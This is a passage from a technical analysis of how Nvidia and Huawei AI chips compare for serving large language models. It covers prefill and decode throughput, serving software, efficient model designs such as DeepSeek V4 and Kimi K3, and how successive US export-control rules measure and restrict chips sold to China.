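The H20's larger memory can also increase its lead to well over 20%. After storing the weights, one H100 has 10 GB left, enough for seven users with 8,192 tokens each, while one H20 has 26 GB left, enough for 19. Both would take about 24 ms per step, so the H20 would produce 2.7 times as many tokens. But eight H100s serving as many of these users as fit in memory would produce about 17,000 tokens per second, while eight H20s would produce about 9,900.

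The claim doesn't hold for prefill, where the H20 is far slower. Processing one 4,096-token prompt takes the chip as long as 110 decode steps. Operators in China who can get H20s therefore have hardware that is good for decode but poor for prefill. The US government has at times blocked and at times allowed exports of the chip to China.

According to *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026), Huawei says its Ascend 950PR has 2.87 times the inference performance of the H20. But that figure is the ratio of the chips' peak FP16 speeds, which applies only to prefill. In decode, the 950PR takes 43.8 ms to read 70 GB of weights and the H20 takes 17.5 ms, so the 950PR would be slower for batches of up to about 92 users.

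The effect of batch size also appears in tests. TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* compares two cards whose peak performance differs 5.7-fold. Their measured speeds differed by 7% with 8 users and by 64% with 256 users.

### Huawei's tests with DeepSeek-R1

Zuo and colleagues, from Huawei and the Chinese inference company SiliconFlow, measured how fast the CloudMatrix 384 serves DeepSeek-R1. They used 96 of its Ascend 910Cs for prefill and 160 for decode. The 910C has no FP8 arithmetic, so they converted the model to INT8, an 8-bit integer format. The converted model scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

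The figures for Nvidia chips are second-hand. Those for the H800 come from DeepSeek, and those for the H100 come from the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The last column shows decode speed divided by each chip's memory bandwidth.

| Chip and test | Who ran it | Prefill (tokens/s per chip) | Prefill per TFLOP/s | Decode (tokens/s per chip) | Time per token (ms) | Decode per TFLOP/s | Decode per TB/s |
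|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Huawei and SiliconFlow | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 49.4 | 1.29 | 607 |
| H100 | SGLang developers | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 55.6 | 1.10 | 648 |
| H800, test run | DeepSeek | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 50.2 | 1.17 | 694 |
| H800, live service | DeepSeek | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | about 50 | 0.93 | 552 |

The 910C was about 10% slower than the H100 in both prefill and decode. Compared with DeepSeek's test run on the H800, it was 28% slower in prefill and 16% slower in decode. It was faster than DeepSeek's live service, but a live service has to handle uneven traffic and requests of different lengths.

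Huawei's headline prefill figure is higher, at 6,688 tokens per second, but it is a projection that assumes every expert receives the same amount of work. The same assumption raises the H100's figure to 7,417.

Zuo and colleagues emphasise tokens per second per TFLOP/s, and on decode the 910C leads all the Nvidia results by this measure. But the measure divides by peak compute, which often isn't what limits speed. The 910C has 76% of the H100's 8-bit peak and 96% of its memory bandwidth, so it would score 26% higher on a memory-bound program even if both chips' software were equally good. An H20 decoding for a few users would score eight times as high as an H100, although it is only 19% faster. When decode speed is divided by bandwidth instead, the 910C falls behind both Nvidia test runs.

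Bandwidth wasn't the only limit in Huawei's test either. Each step took about 84 ms and produced an average of 1.7 tokens per user, because the model also predicted one additional token, with an assumed accuracy of 70%. A 910C could read its entire 128 GB of memory in 40 ms, so other work must have taken at least half of the step. Faster memory alone would therefore speed up such a system less than the simple formula predicts.

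The main attention programs were not the cause. When memory was the limit, they used 84.1% of the memory bandwidth on an Ascend die, compared with 89.6% for DeepSeek's programs on Nvidia's H800. When computation was the limit, they reached 65.4% of peak arithmetic, compared with 66.7% on the H800. For this one operation, Huawei's software is nearly as efficient as DeepSeek's on Nvidia chips.

The throughput figures also depend on how long users are willing to wait. With 4,096-token prompts, the 910C achieved:

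- 1,943 tokens per second with 96 users per chip and 49.4 ms per token
- 974 with 24 users and 24.6 ms
- 538 with 8 users and 14.9 ms

Serving each user 3.3 times as fast therefore cut the chip's output by a factor of 3.6. Shorter conversations, with a 1,024-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, left room for 128 users and raised throughput to 2,733 tokens per second.

Another Huawei team reports a peak of 2,400 tokens per second per 910C at about 50 ms per token in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). That is 24% more than Zuo and colleagues measured, though the conversations may have been shorter. In its live service, the team usually aims for 35 ms per token, which requires smaller batches and so lowers each chip's throughput below the peak.

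### Independent measurements

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that repeatedly tests popular models on many chips as the software changes. Chipmakers contribute hardware and optimised settings, but SemiAnalysis runs the tests and publishes the code. Each result is a curve, because a chip can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. In one example from *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut output per chip from 5,900 to 200.

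Comparisons between chips depend heavily on the point chosen on this curve. SemiAnalysis found that a GB200 NVL72 rack delivered up to 55 times the H100's throughput per chip at 75 tokens per second per user. No single datasheet figure differs by that much. The H100 probably has to use very small batches to reach that speed, while the rack can spread the model over many more chips and keep its batches large.

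Memory capacity also affects throughput, because it limits how many users' caches fit. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 but the same bandwidth. On DeepSeek-V4 Pro, it reached up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput with the same serving software, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. The GB300's FP4 arithmetic is also 1.5 times as fast, but SemiAnalysis attributes the gain mainly to the additional memory, which allowed a better division of the model.

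Capacity matters even more for coding agents, because they resend long histories that the server must process again unless they are still in its cache. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions at once on B300s, which had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, and 91% of the input was already in the chips' HBM. On B200s, which had room for 22 million tokens and ran about half as many sessions, only 73% was in HBM, and nearly 20% was loaded from the servers' slower ordinary memory. Reuse can fall abruptly when the cache runs out of room. On one B300 server running Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, SemiAnalysis found that throughput rose with the number of simultaneous sessions up to eight. Beyond that, sessions kept pushing one another's caches out of memory, and the share of reused input fell below 10%, although 95% was theoretically possible.

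Reused input also makes some throughput figures misleading. SemiAnalysis lists the H200 at 2,497 tokens per second per chip on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, with about three simultaneous sessions at 153 tokens per second each. Together, those sessions produce only about 460 tokens of output per second, so the 2,497 must be mostly input, much of it reread from a cache. That total isn't comparable with Huawei's decode figures.

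InferenceX's chip list in August 2026 included only Nvidia and AMD products, so it offers no direct comparison with Huawei. SemiAnalysis has, however, examined how the Ascend 950DT runs DeepSeek-V4. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, analysed a recording of three decode steps of the smaller Flash version on 16 devices. Three features of the chip or its software address problems that slowed earlier systems:

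- A separate engine handles communication, so it doesn't take up arithmetic cores as it did on DeepSeek's H800s.
- Small processor cores on the chip plan the attention work, which avoids waiting for the server's host processor.
- The chip computes the expert that every token uses while it runs the experts that the router picked, so the shared expert adds no time.

The analysis gives no tokens-per-second figure for the chip. Shan and colleagues write that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software properly supported the model on the day it came out in April 2026. For DeepSeek's previous generation, only Nvidia's software did so on the first day.

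Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax claims 1,589 tokens per second per 950DT, about the same as rival models achieve on the GB300. Because the models differ, this is weak evidence of how the chips compare. The GB300 has twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth, and M4 may need to read less data per token.

DeepSeek has also published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Faisal's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026) reports that in two hours of live traffic on the Ascend 950, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens and the median wait for the first token was 277 ms. Such a short wait suggests that the servers had already cached most of the input. Even so,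 these results are evidence that Huawei's chips can run a large commercial service.

### How much serving software matters

Serving software controls which requests to batch, where to keep their caches and which kernels to run. The most widely used programs are vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. SemiAnalysis found a nearly fivefold difference between two such programs on the same GB300 rack, larger than the difference between many chip generations.

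Software also improves quickly after a model comes out. Shan and colleagues followed DeepSeek-V4 Pro for six weeks:

- On Nvidia's B200, throughput per megawatt rose about 1.7-fold, from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second, at 50 tokens per second per user.
- On the B300, throughput tripled in less than a week, thanks to a faster program for the experts and a better division of the model.
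- On AMD's MI355X, throughput rose more than 100-fold in about a month.

The AMD figure started from a very low base, since the first version gave each user only one or two tokens per second. Most of the gain came from replacing generic PyTorch code with specialised kernels, and some came from switching from FP8 to FP4. A test in the first week would have greatly understated the chip's capability. Early results on Huawei's chips may also understate their capability, especially for models that nobody has adapted to them.

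Poor placement of caches can also waste a fast chip. Quilici and colleagues tested a setup on the GB200 in which each chip stored the caches of a different group of users. Requests from returning users often went to a chip that didn't have their caches, so the server had to process their whole history again. It reused only 28.8% of the input, although 96% was possible. At a slightly higher load, its throughput was 40% lower than when the chips shared the work for every user.

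When a server handles only one user, software can keep it far below the speed its memory bandwidth allows. SemiAnalysis tested this with GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model that reads about 42 GB of weights per token in FP8. Eight B200s have a combined bandwidth of 64 TB/s, enough for about 1,500 tokens per second. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the fastest conventional program reached 114 tokens per second in FP8 on the similar B300.

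The main cause is delay rather than bandwidth. Each token requires thousands of separate kernels, and the chip loses a little time between one and the next. A program called TileRT avoids this by combining the whole decode step into one kernel that runs continuously. It reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s, three times as fast as the conventional program but still less than a quarter of the limit. It serves only one user at a time, and its developers have to rewrite much of it for each new model design.

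Software for Huawei's Ascend chips is improving in the same way. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main libraries on 30 September 2026, including those for attention, matrix products and communication between experts. Any operator can now use much of the work that engineers did for DeepSeek's own service.

### Running prefill and decode on different chips

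If the same chips handle both prefill and decode, a long prompt can interrupt the answers of every other user. Many operators therefore use one group of chips for prefill and another for decode, and send the KV cache from the first group to the second. Each group can then use the batch size and the way of splitting the model across chips that suit its work.

The transfer usually needs little bandwidth. SemiAnalysis estimates the required bandwidth by dividing the cache's size by the prefill time. A 4,096-token prompt on the 70-billion-weight model produces 0.67 GB of cache. A 950PR running at its peak would need 0.62 seconds for the prefill, so it would have to send only about 1.1 GB/s. A typical network card can send 50 GB/s.

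This arrangement gives chips with slow memory a use. Suppose an operator has four chips and serves requests with 4,096-token prompts and 500-token answers, decoding for 64 users at a time. At peak speeds, and ignoring the growth of the caches during the answers, the chips could handle:

- 3.4 requests per second with four 950PRs that each do both stages
- 4.5 with three 950PRs for prefill and one 950DT for decode
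- 5.2 with four 950DTs that each do both stages

The mixed group does a third more work than the four 950PRs and only 12% less than the four 950DTs, although three of its chips have slow memory. Part of the 12% gap arises because the fastest 950DT also has faster arithmetic. Huawei designed the two chips for this division of labour, although memory supply also influenced its choice.

The right mix of the two chips depends on the requests. If the answers were ten times as long, one 950PR could supply about four 950DTs, and more 950PRs would add little. Coding agents send very long prompts, but a server with enough memory can reuse cached results for most of the input. If it reuses 95% of an 88,000-token input, it must process about 4,400 new tokens for an answer of about 400. That ratio is close to the one in the example, but decode has to read the longer conversation's cache at every step,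 so the operator would need more 950DTs.

Huawei's cloud service already mixes chips. It runs prefill on both the older 910B and the 910C, but decode only on 910Cs in a CloudMatrix, whose fast links suit the constant exchange of data between experts. Huawei has also split decode between groups of dies, and in one setup for DeepSeek's models, 480 dies computed attention and 288 ran the experts. Attention needs more memory as conversations grow, while the experts' work depends only on the number of tokens, so the operator can expand each group separately.

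Running prefill and decode on separate chips doesn't remove every delay. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that, on GB200 and GB300 racks set up this way, the wait for the first token differed more than the speed of the answer. Coding agents start many helper agents at once, each with a new, uncached prompt, which can overload the prefill chips while the decode chips still have capacity.

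An operator with only one kind of chip can respond to such changes by moving chips between stages. An operator with both 950PRs and 950DTs has less freedom to do this, because a 950PR moved to decode reads its memory at 40% of the 950DT's speed.

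## Model designs that need less computation and less memory traffic

However an operator divides prefill and decode between chips, the model itself determines how many operations and bytes each token needs. Developers with limited hardware therefore redesign the model. Most of their techniques save one resource and use more of another:

| Technique | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity | Link traffic |
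|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | saves | saves with few users | costs | costs |
| Latent attention | costs in decode | saves | saves | saves when caches move |
| Sparse attention | saves on long texts | saves on long texts | costs slightly | no change |
| Compressed attention | saves on long texts | saves on long texts | saves | saves when caches move |
| 8-bit and 4-bit formats | saves if the chip supports them | saves | saves | saves |
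| Multi-token prediction | costs | saves | costs slightly | costs slightly |

### Mixture of experts

According to Zhao and colleagues, training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. V3 needs about a tenth of the arithmetic but more memory, because at 8 bits per weight its weights take up 671 GB and Llama's take up 405 GB. This trade-off suits a developer short of computing power better than one short of HBM.

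For a single user, V3 reads 37 GB of weights per token instead of 405 GB. The saving shrinks as more users are served at once, because their tokens use different experts. If tokens from 100 users are routed to experts at random, they use 96% of the experts, and the chips have to read nearly the whole model at every step.

The experts also need link bandwidth, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, gives a formula for how much. For each number in a token's vector, an expert of width d performs 6d operations, while the chips send one byte to the expert and two back. That is 2d operations per byte sent, or 6,144 in V4-Pro, where d is 3,072. A chip can hide all of this traffic behind computation if its peak performance divided by its link bandwidth is no higher than this ratio.

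In FP8, this ratio is about 9,900 for the H800, 5,600 for the B300 in a 72-chip rack and 1,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The Huawei chip could hide the traffic behind computation even if its bandwidth to distant chips were only a quarter of its link bandwidth. DeepSeek also dropped V3's rule that a token may use experts on at most four servers.

### Latent and sparse attention

DeepSeek introduced latent attention with its V2 model in 2024. The model compresses the keys and values of all attention heads into one short vector per token and layer, and stores only that vector. In V3 the vector has 576 numbers, so the stored vectors for all 61 layers take up 70 KB per token in a 16-bit format. Zhao and colleagues list 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 KB for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

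Latent attention also changes which chips suit long conversations. All 128 of V3's attention heads use the same stored vector, so during decode the chip performs about 240 operations per byte of cache it reads, 30 times as many as for Llama 3 70B in the same format. At that ratio, computation limits the H20, whose ridge point is 37, while memory bandwidth still limits the H100, whose ridge point is 295. The H100 is therefore up to 5.5 times as fast as the H20 on V3's attention, although the H20 is 19% faster on Llama's.

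With latent attention alone, the chip still reads the whole cache for every new token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek avoided most of this reading. A small component called the indexer scores every earlier token against the new one, using short vectors and simple arithmetic. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 entries with the highest scores. For a text of L tokens, the main attention's computation grows with L × 2,048 instead of L². The indexer's computation still grows with L², but each comparison takes far fewer operations. This sparse attention doesn't reduce the memory needed to store the cache, since a later token may need any part of it, and the indexer's vectors take up some additional space.

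DeepSeek added sparse attention to a model it had already trained. It first trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the full attention scores, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion. The new version did about as well as the old one on standard benchmarks and in users' votes, and scored four points higher on an independent test with long texts.

### Compressed attention in V4

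V4 shortens the cache as well. About half of its layers merge the entries of every four tokens into one, and an indexer selects which merged entries to read. The other layers merge the entries of every 128 tokens into one and read all the merged entries, about 8,000 for a million tokens. Each layer also keeps the entries of the latest 128 tokens uncompressed to preserve the detail of nearby text.

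*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its KV cache. The comparison is theoretical, because DeepSeek trained V3.2 only for texts of up to 128,000 tokens. On short texts, V4-Pro needs about a third more operations per token than V3.2, because it uses 49 billion weights per token instead of 37 billion.

### Fewer bits per weight and more tokens per step

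Before training V3 in FP8, DeepSeek tested the format on models with 16 and 230 billion weights, where it reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% compared with a 16-bit format. DeepSeek couldn't get the full benefit of FP8 on the H800, because the chip's tensor cores can't apply the separate scaling factors that small groups of FP8 numbers need. The chip has to move partial results to slower units for this step. Blackwell's tensor cores can apply these factors themselves.

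V4 stores the weights of its experts in FP4. Late in training, DeepSeek rounded these weights to FP4 in every forward pass, so that the model adapted to the rounded values. The experts that the router chooses from hold about 1.55 trillion of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights, and they take up about 770 GB in FP4 instead of 1,550 GB in FP8. FP4 doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because current chips multiply FP4 weights by FP8 data no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers.

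Multi-token prediction lets a chip produce more than one token each time it reads the weights. A small module predicts one extra token, and the main model checks the prediction in its next step. In DeepSeek's service, 80% to 90% of these predictions were right, and users got their answers 1.8 times as fast. Wrong predictions waste arithmetic and cache space, which are scarcer with large batches. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports speedups of 1.25 to 2.11 times, with the largest for a single user.

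### What a tenfold smaller cache does to decode time

Suppose a chip has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, like the H20 and the Ascend 950DT, and one user's conversation has reached a million tokens. Neither V3.2 nor V4-Pro fits on one such chip, but if several chips split the memory reads equally, both models speed up by the same factor.

V3.2 uses 37 billion weights per token, which take up 37 GB in FP8. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token. About 24 billion of these belong to the chosen experts and take half a byte each, and the other 25 billion take about one byte each, so the total is also about 37 GB.

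vLLM, in *DeepSeek V4 in vLLM*, puts V4's cache for a million tokens at 9.62 GiB in a 16-bit format and about half that in practice, or 5 GB. By DeepSeek's ratio, V3.2's would be about 50 GB. If the chip read the whole cache at each step, the times would be:

- V3.2: (37 + 50) GB ÷ 4 TB/s ≈ 21.8 ms
- V4-Pro: (37 + 5) GB ÷ 4 TB/s = 10.5 ms

The cache is ten times smaller, but decode is only 2.1 times as fast, because the chip still has to read the weights.

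Even this overstates the gain, because both models read only part of their caches. V3.2 has to read the indexer's vectors for all million tokens, about 8 GB in FP8, and then a small number of selected entries. V4-Pro's indexer covers a quarter as many entries, in half as many layers, with half the bits. Including the rest of its attention, V4-Pro reads about 0.7 GB:

- V3.2: (37 + 8) GB ÷ 4 TB/s ≈ 11.3 ms
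- V4-Pro: (37 + 0.7) GB ÷ 4 TB/s ≈ 9.4 ms

For one user, V4-Pro is therefore only about 1.2 times as fast as V3.2. The difference almost disappears in a conversation of 8,192 tokens, because V3.2's entire cache is then only about 0.4 GB.

The smaller cache matters much more when an operator fills the memory with conversations. Sixteen 950DTs with 144 GB each can hold V3.2 and about 32 conversations of a million tokens each, or V4-Pro and about 300. If tokens are routed to experts at random and memory reads are the only limit on speed, generating one token for every conversation takes about 11 ms with V3.2 and 15.5 ms with V4-Pro. Throughput is then about 2,900 tokens per second with V3.2 and 19,000 with V4-Pro, more than six times as many. Most of this gain comes from fitting more conversations in memory, which spreads the reading of V4-Pro's weights across many more of them.

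### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

For a single user of V4-Pro, weights make up 98% of what the chip reads, so a faster answer requires fewer or smaller weights. DeepSeek's next model uses 16 billion weights per token in decode, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Even if each weight takes up one byte, a chip with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth could read them in 4 ms.

During prefill, the model uses only 8 billion weights per token. The first 20 of its 40 layers process the whole prompt, and the later layers derive most of their cache from the output of the first 20. Groups of layers also share one cache, stored in FP4. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed.

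The model has 552 billion weights in its main network and another 196 billion in lookup tables. The text alone determines which table entries the model will use, so a server can keep the tables in ordinary memory and fetch the entries in advance. This helps operators who can buy ordinary memory more easily than HBM.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot took a different approach to long contexts in Kimi K3, released in July 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, 69 of the model's 93 layers use a method called Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 use a form of latent attention. The model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token.

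Kimi Delta Attention, used in 69 of the model's 93 layers, keeps a fixed-size memory instead of a cache that grows with the text. For each new token, the layer looks up the value stored under that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes the difference, while gradually reducing the weight of older content. The other 24 layers store an entry for every token, so the cache grows about a quarter as fast as it would if all 93 did.

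In the announcement *Kimi K3*, Kimi (2026) estimates that the new design and better training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor K2 at turning computation into capability. Moonshot used this gain to build a larger model. K2 had about a trillion weights and used 32 billion per token. K3's weights take up at least 1.4 TB in a 4-bit format, and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators with fast links. When serving one user, a chip with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth would need about 13 ms per token to read K3's active weights, compared with 9.4 ms to read everything V4-Pro needs with a million tokens of context.

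### Whether efficiency defeats export controls

The computation needed to reach a given capability can fall quickly. DeepSeek found V4.1-Flash's base model, the version before post-training, comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. Assuming six operations per active weight for each training token, V4.1-Flash took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek published the two models five months apart. At that pace, a fixed stock of chips can soon produce models that once required a much larger stock.

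How much more efficient model designs weaken export controls depends on the aim of the controls. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, and one country has an eighth of its rival's computing capacity. It would reach each capability about three years after its rival could. Controls meant to deny it a capability permanently would fail, but controls meant to preserve the rival's lead could still work, because the rival would use the same savings to build something better.

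Both sides have access to many of the same savings. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, and anyone can run V4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips using vLLM. Another developer adopted Kimi Delta Attention after finding that it improved small models, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports. The leading American companies publish less about their designs, so they may benefit more from the exchange.

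Some techniques help the side with weaker hardware more. A smaller cache is most useful to an operator who can't get enough HBM, and V3's routing rule was most useful to a company with slow links. FP4 arithmetic helps the side with stronger hardware more, because Blackwell supports it and Hopper and the Ascend 910C don't. DeepSeek chose a 4-bit format for V4.1-Flash's cache that any chip can convert before computing, so the format saves memory even on chips without FP4 arithmetic.

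Developers also find other uses for the computation they save. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that open models perform worse on hard tasks partly because their developers spend too little computation on post-training. DeepSeek raised its post-training budget to more than 10% of the cost of the initial training. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot used the computation it saved for reinforcement learning in 51 million small virtual machines.

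Serving a model can use up the remaining savings from an efficient design. When DeepSeek raised V4.1-Flash's reasoning effort from 25 to its maximum of 100, the share of tasks the model solved in a programming benchmark rose from 66.0% to 74.2%, but it produced roughly 2.5 times as many tokens across DeepSeek's tests. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, says that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's release because it was short of computing capacity.

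DeepSeek's papers mention its chip shortage only briefly. Zhao and colleagues write that the network design for V3 could connect 16,384 chips, but that the company installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* described the gap between open and closed models as widening. In 2026, *DeepSeek-V4* put V4-Pro's reasoning three to six months behind the best closed models.

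A lag of a few months suggests that efficient design has offset part of the hardware gap, but DeepSeek warns against reading too much into benchmark scores. V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on many tests, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which requires expert scientific knowledge, it scored 31.2%, compared with 51.8% for Anthropic's Opus 5. DeepSeek expects further progress to require more data, larger models and more reinforcement learning, all of which need more computation.

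## What the export and import rules measure and permit

The US and Chinese governments now both decide which Nvidia chips a Chinese developer can buy. The US rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. BIS has limited arithmetic speed since October 2022, and has added and dropped limits on link bandwidth and memory bandwidth since then. Nvidia has usually responded with a chip that is slow only in what the current rule measures.

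| Rule | What it limits | Main thresholds | Chips that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | peak performance combined with link bandwidth | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | TPP of 4,800, or less at high density | H20 |
| December 2024 | bandwidth per area of HBM sold separately | 2 GB/s per mm² | no new Nvidia chip |
| April 2025 | memory bandwidth and link bandwidth | 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, according to Reuters | RTX Pro 6000D |
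| January 2026 | TPP and total DRAM bandwidth | 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | H200, MI325X |
| November 2026 | total TPP that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad | 12,000,000 | none so far |

### TPP and performance density

The rules measure a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add pairs, in trillions per second. Each pair counts as two operations, so total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result applies, and the gain from sparsity doesn't count, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain.

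Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip's rating from rising just because it offers smaller formats. The H20 has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368 in FP16 and 296 × 8 = 2,368 in FP8. The H200 comes to about 15,800 in either format. The B300 is an exception, because its FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak. In an eight-chip server, each B300 has a TPP of 36,000 in FP8 and 54,000 in FP4, and the rules use the higher figure.

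The other measure relates TPP to the size of the chip:

**performance density = TPP ÷ die area in mm²**

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |
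| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | over 30 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

The four Hopper chips in the table all have 814 mm² dies, so their performance densities differ only because Nvidia disabled most of the H20's arithmetic capacity.

### October 2022: arithmetic and links

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted a chip only if it reached both a peak performance of 4,800, on the measure BIS later named TPP, and a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s in and out of the chip. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the new export categories, shows that the transfer limit excluded traffic to and from "volatile memories". HBM is a volatile memory, meaning it loses its contents without power, so the rule did not limit memory bandwidth.

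The A100 was just above the first limit and reached the second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing the links without reducing arithmetic speed. It did this with the A800 and then the H800. The H800's links to other GPUs carry 400 GB/s, and its connection to the server's host processor, which also counts towards the second limit, adds 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s.

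The H800 could therefore go to China even though its TPP was 3.3 times the threshold. It was as fast as the H100 for any job that fits on one chip. Its slower links mainly affected large training runs that use tensor parallelism, and DeepSeek avoided most of that slowdown by designing V3 around the slower links.

### October 2023: performance density

A year later, BIS stopped using link bandwidth to identify restricted chips and added performance density, according to the National Law Review. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was meant to catch chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training. It divided restricted chips into two categories, with thresholds that Export Compliance Daily lists as follows:

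- **3A090.a:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92
- **3A090.b:** a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to 5.92

Density matters because buyers can connect many small chips. A chip with a quarter of an H100's performance and die area (about 204 mm²) would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, and four of them would do the work of one H100. But the small chip would still fall into the stricter category because its density would be the same as the H100's, 19.4.

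Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, so only the conditions that start at a TPP of 1,600 could apply, and its density of 2.9 is below the lowest threshold in those conditions, 3.2. The density is low because the die is large. A chip with the same TPP on a die half the size would have a density of 5.8 and would need a licence. The density limit therefore gives vendors a reason to sell a large die with most of its arithmetic units disabled. This is an expensive way to make a slow chip, but it leaves plenty of room along the die's edge for memory connections.

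The H20 also has the 900 GB/s links that the H800 had lost, since BIS no longer counted link bandwidth. Because BIS had never counted memory bandwidth, the rule barely affected decode, though it cut the performance available for training and prefill by a factor of 6.7.

IFP says the H200's TPP is almost ten times the new threshold. That is correct for the limit of 1,600 that applies to chips with high density, but the H200's TPP is only 3.3 times the general limit of 4,800.

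### December 2024: high-bandwidth memory

The next rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, extended the controls to HBM itself. It restricts memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per mm², calculated by dividing a stack's bandwidth by the area of the stack or its package. Each of the H100's five stacks delivers 670 GB/s from roughly 110 mm², or about 6 GB/s per mm², three times the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues read the rule as generally permitting HBM2, an older standard, and restricting HBM2E and later standards.

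The limit applies only to memory not yet packaged with a processor. A Chinese company could still buy an H20 with 96 GB of HBM, but Huawei couldn't buy the same stacks for its own chips. The rule therefore reduced the number of accelerators China could make but didn't affect the memory bandwidth of those it could import.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

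### April 2025: the H20 needs a licence

BIS first limited the memory bandwidth of finished chips by letter rather than by a published rule. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s and parts it could no longer sell.

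The numerical limit became public through the press. In August 2025 Reuters reported that it was 1.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and that Nvidia had designed a chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, with 1,398 GB/s. The chip uses GDDR, the type of memory used in graphics cards, instead of HBM. It would need at least 50 ms to read 70 GB of weights, compared with 17.5 ms for the H20, so this limit did slow decode.

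The US block on H20 sales to China didn't last long. Nvidia said in July 2025 that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that the company would give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese government was the larger obstacle.

### January 2026: the H200

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the legal text in January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously reviewed applications for such chips under a presumption of denial. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. A chip that reaches either limit remains under the presumption of denial. In 2022,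 BIS restricted a chip only if it reached both of that year's limits.

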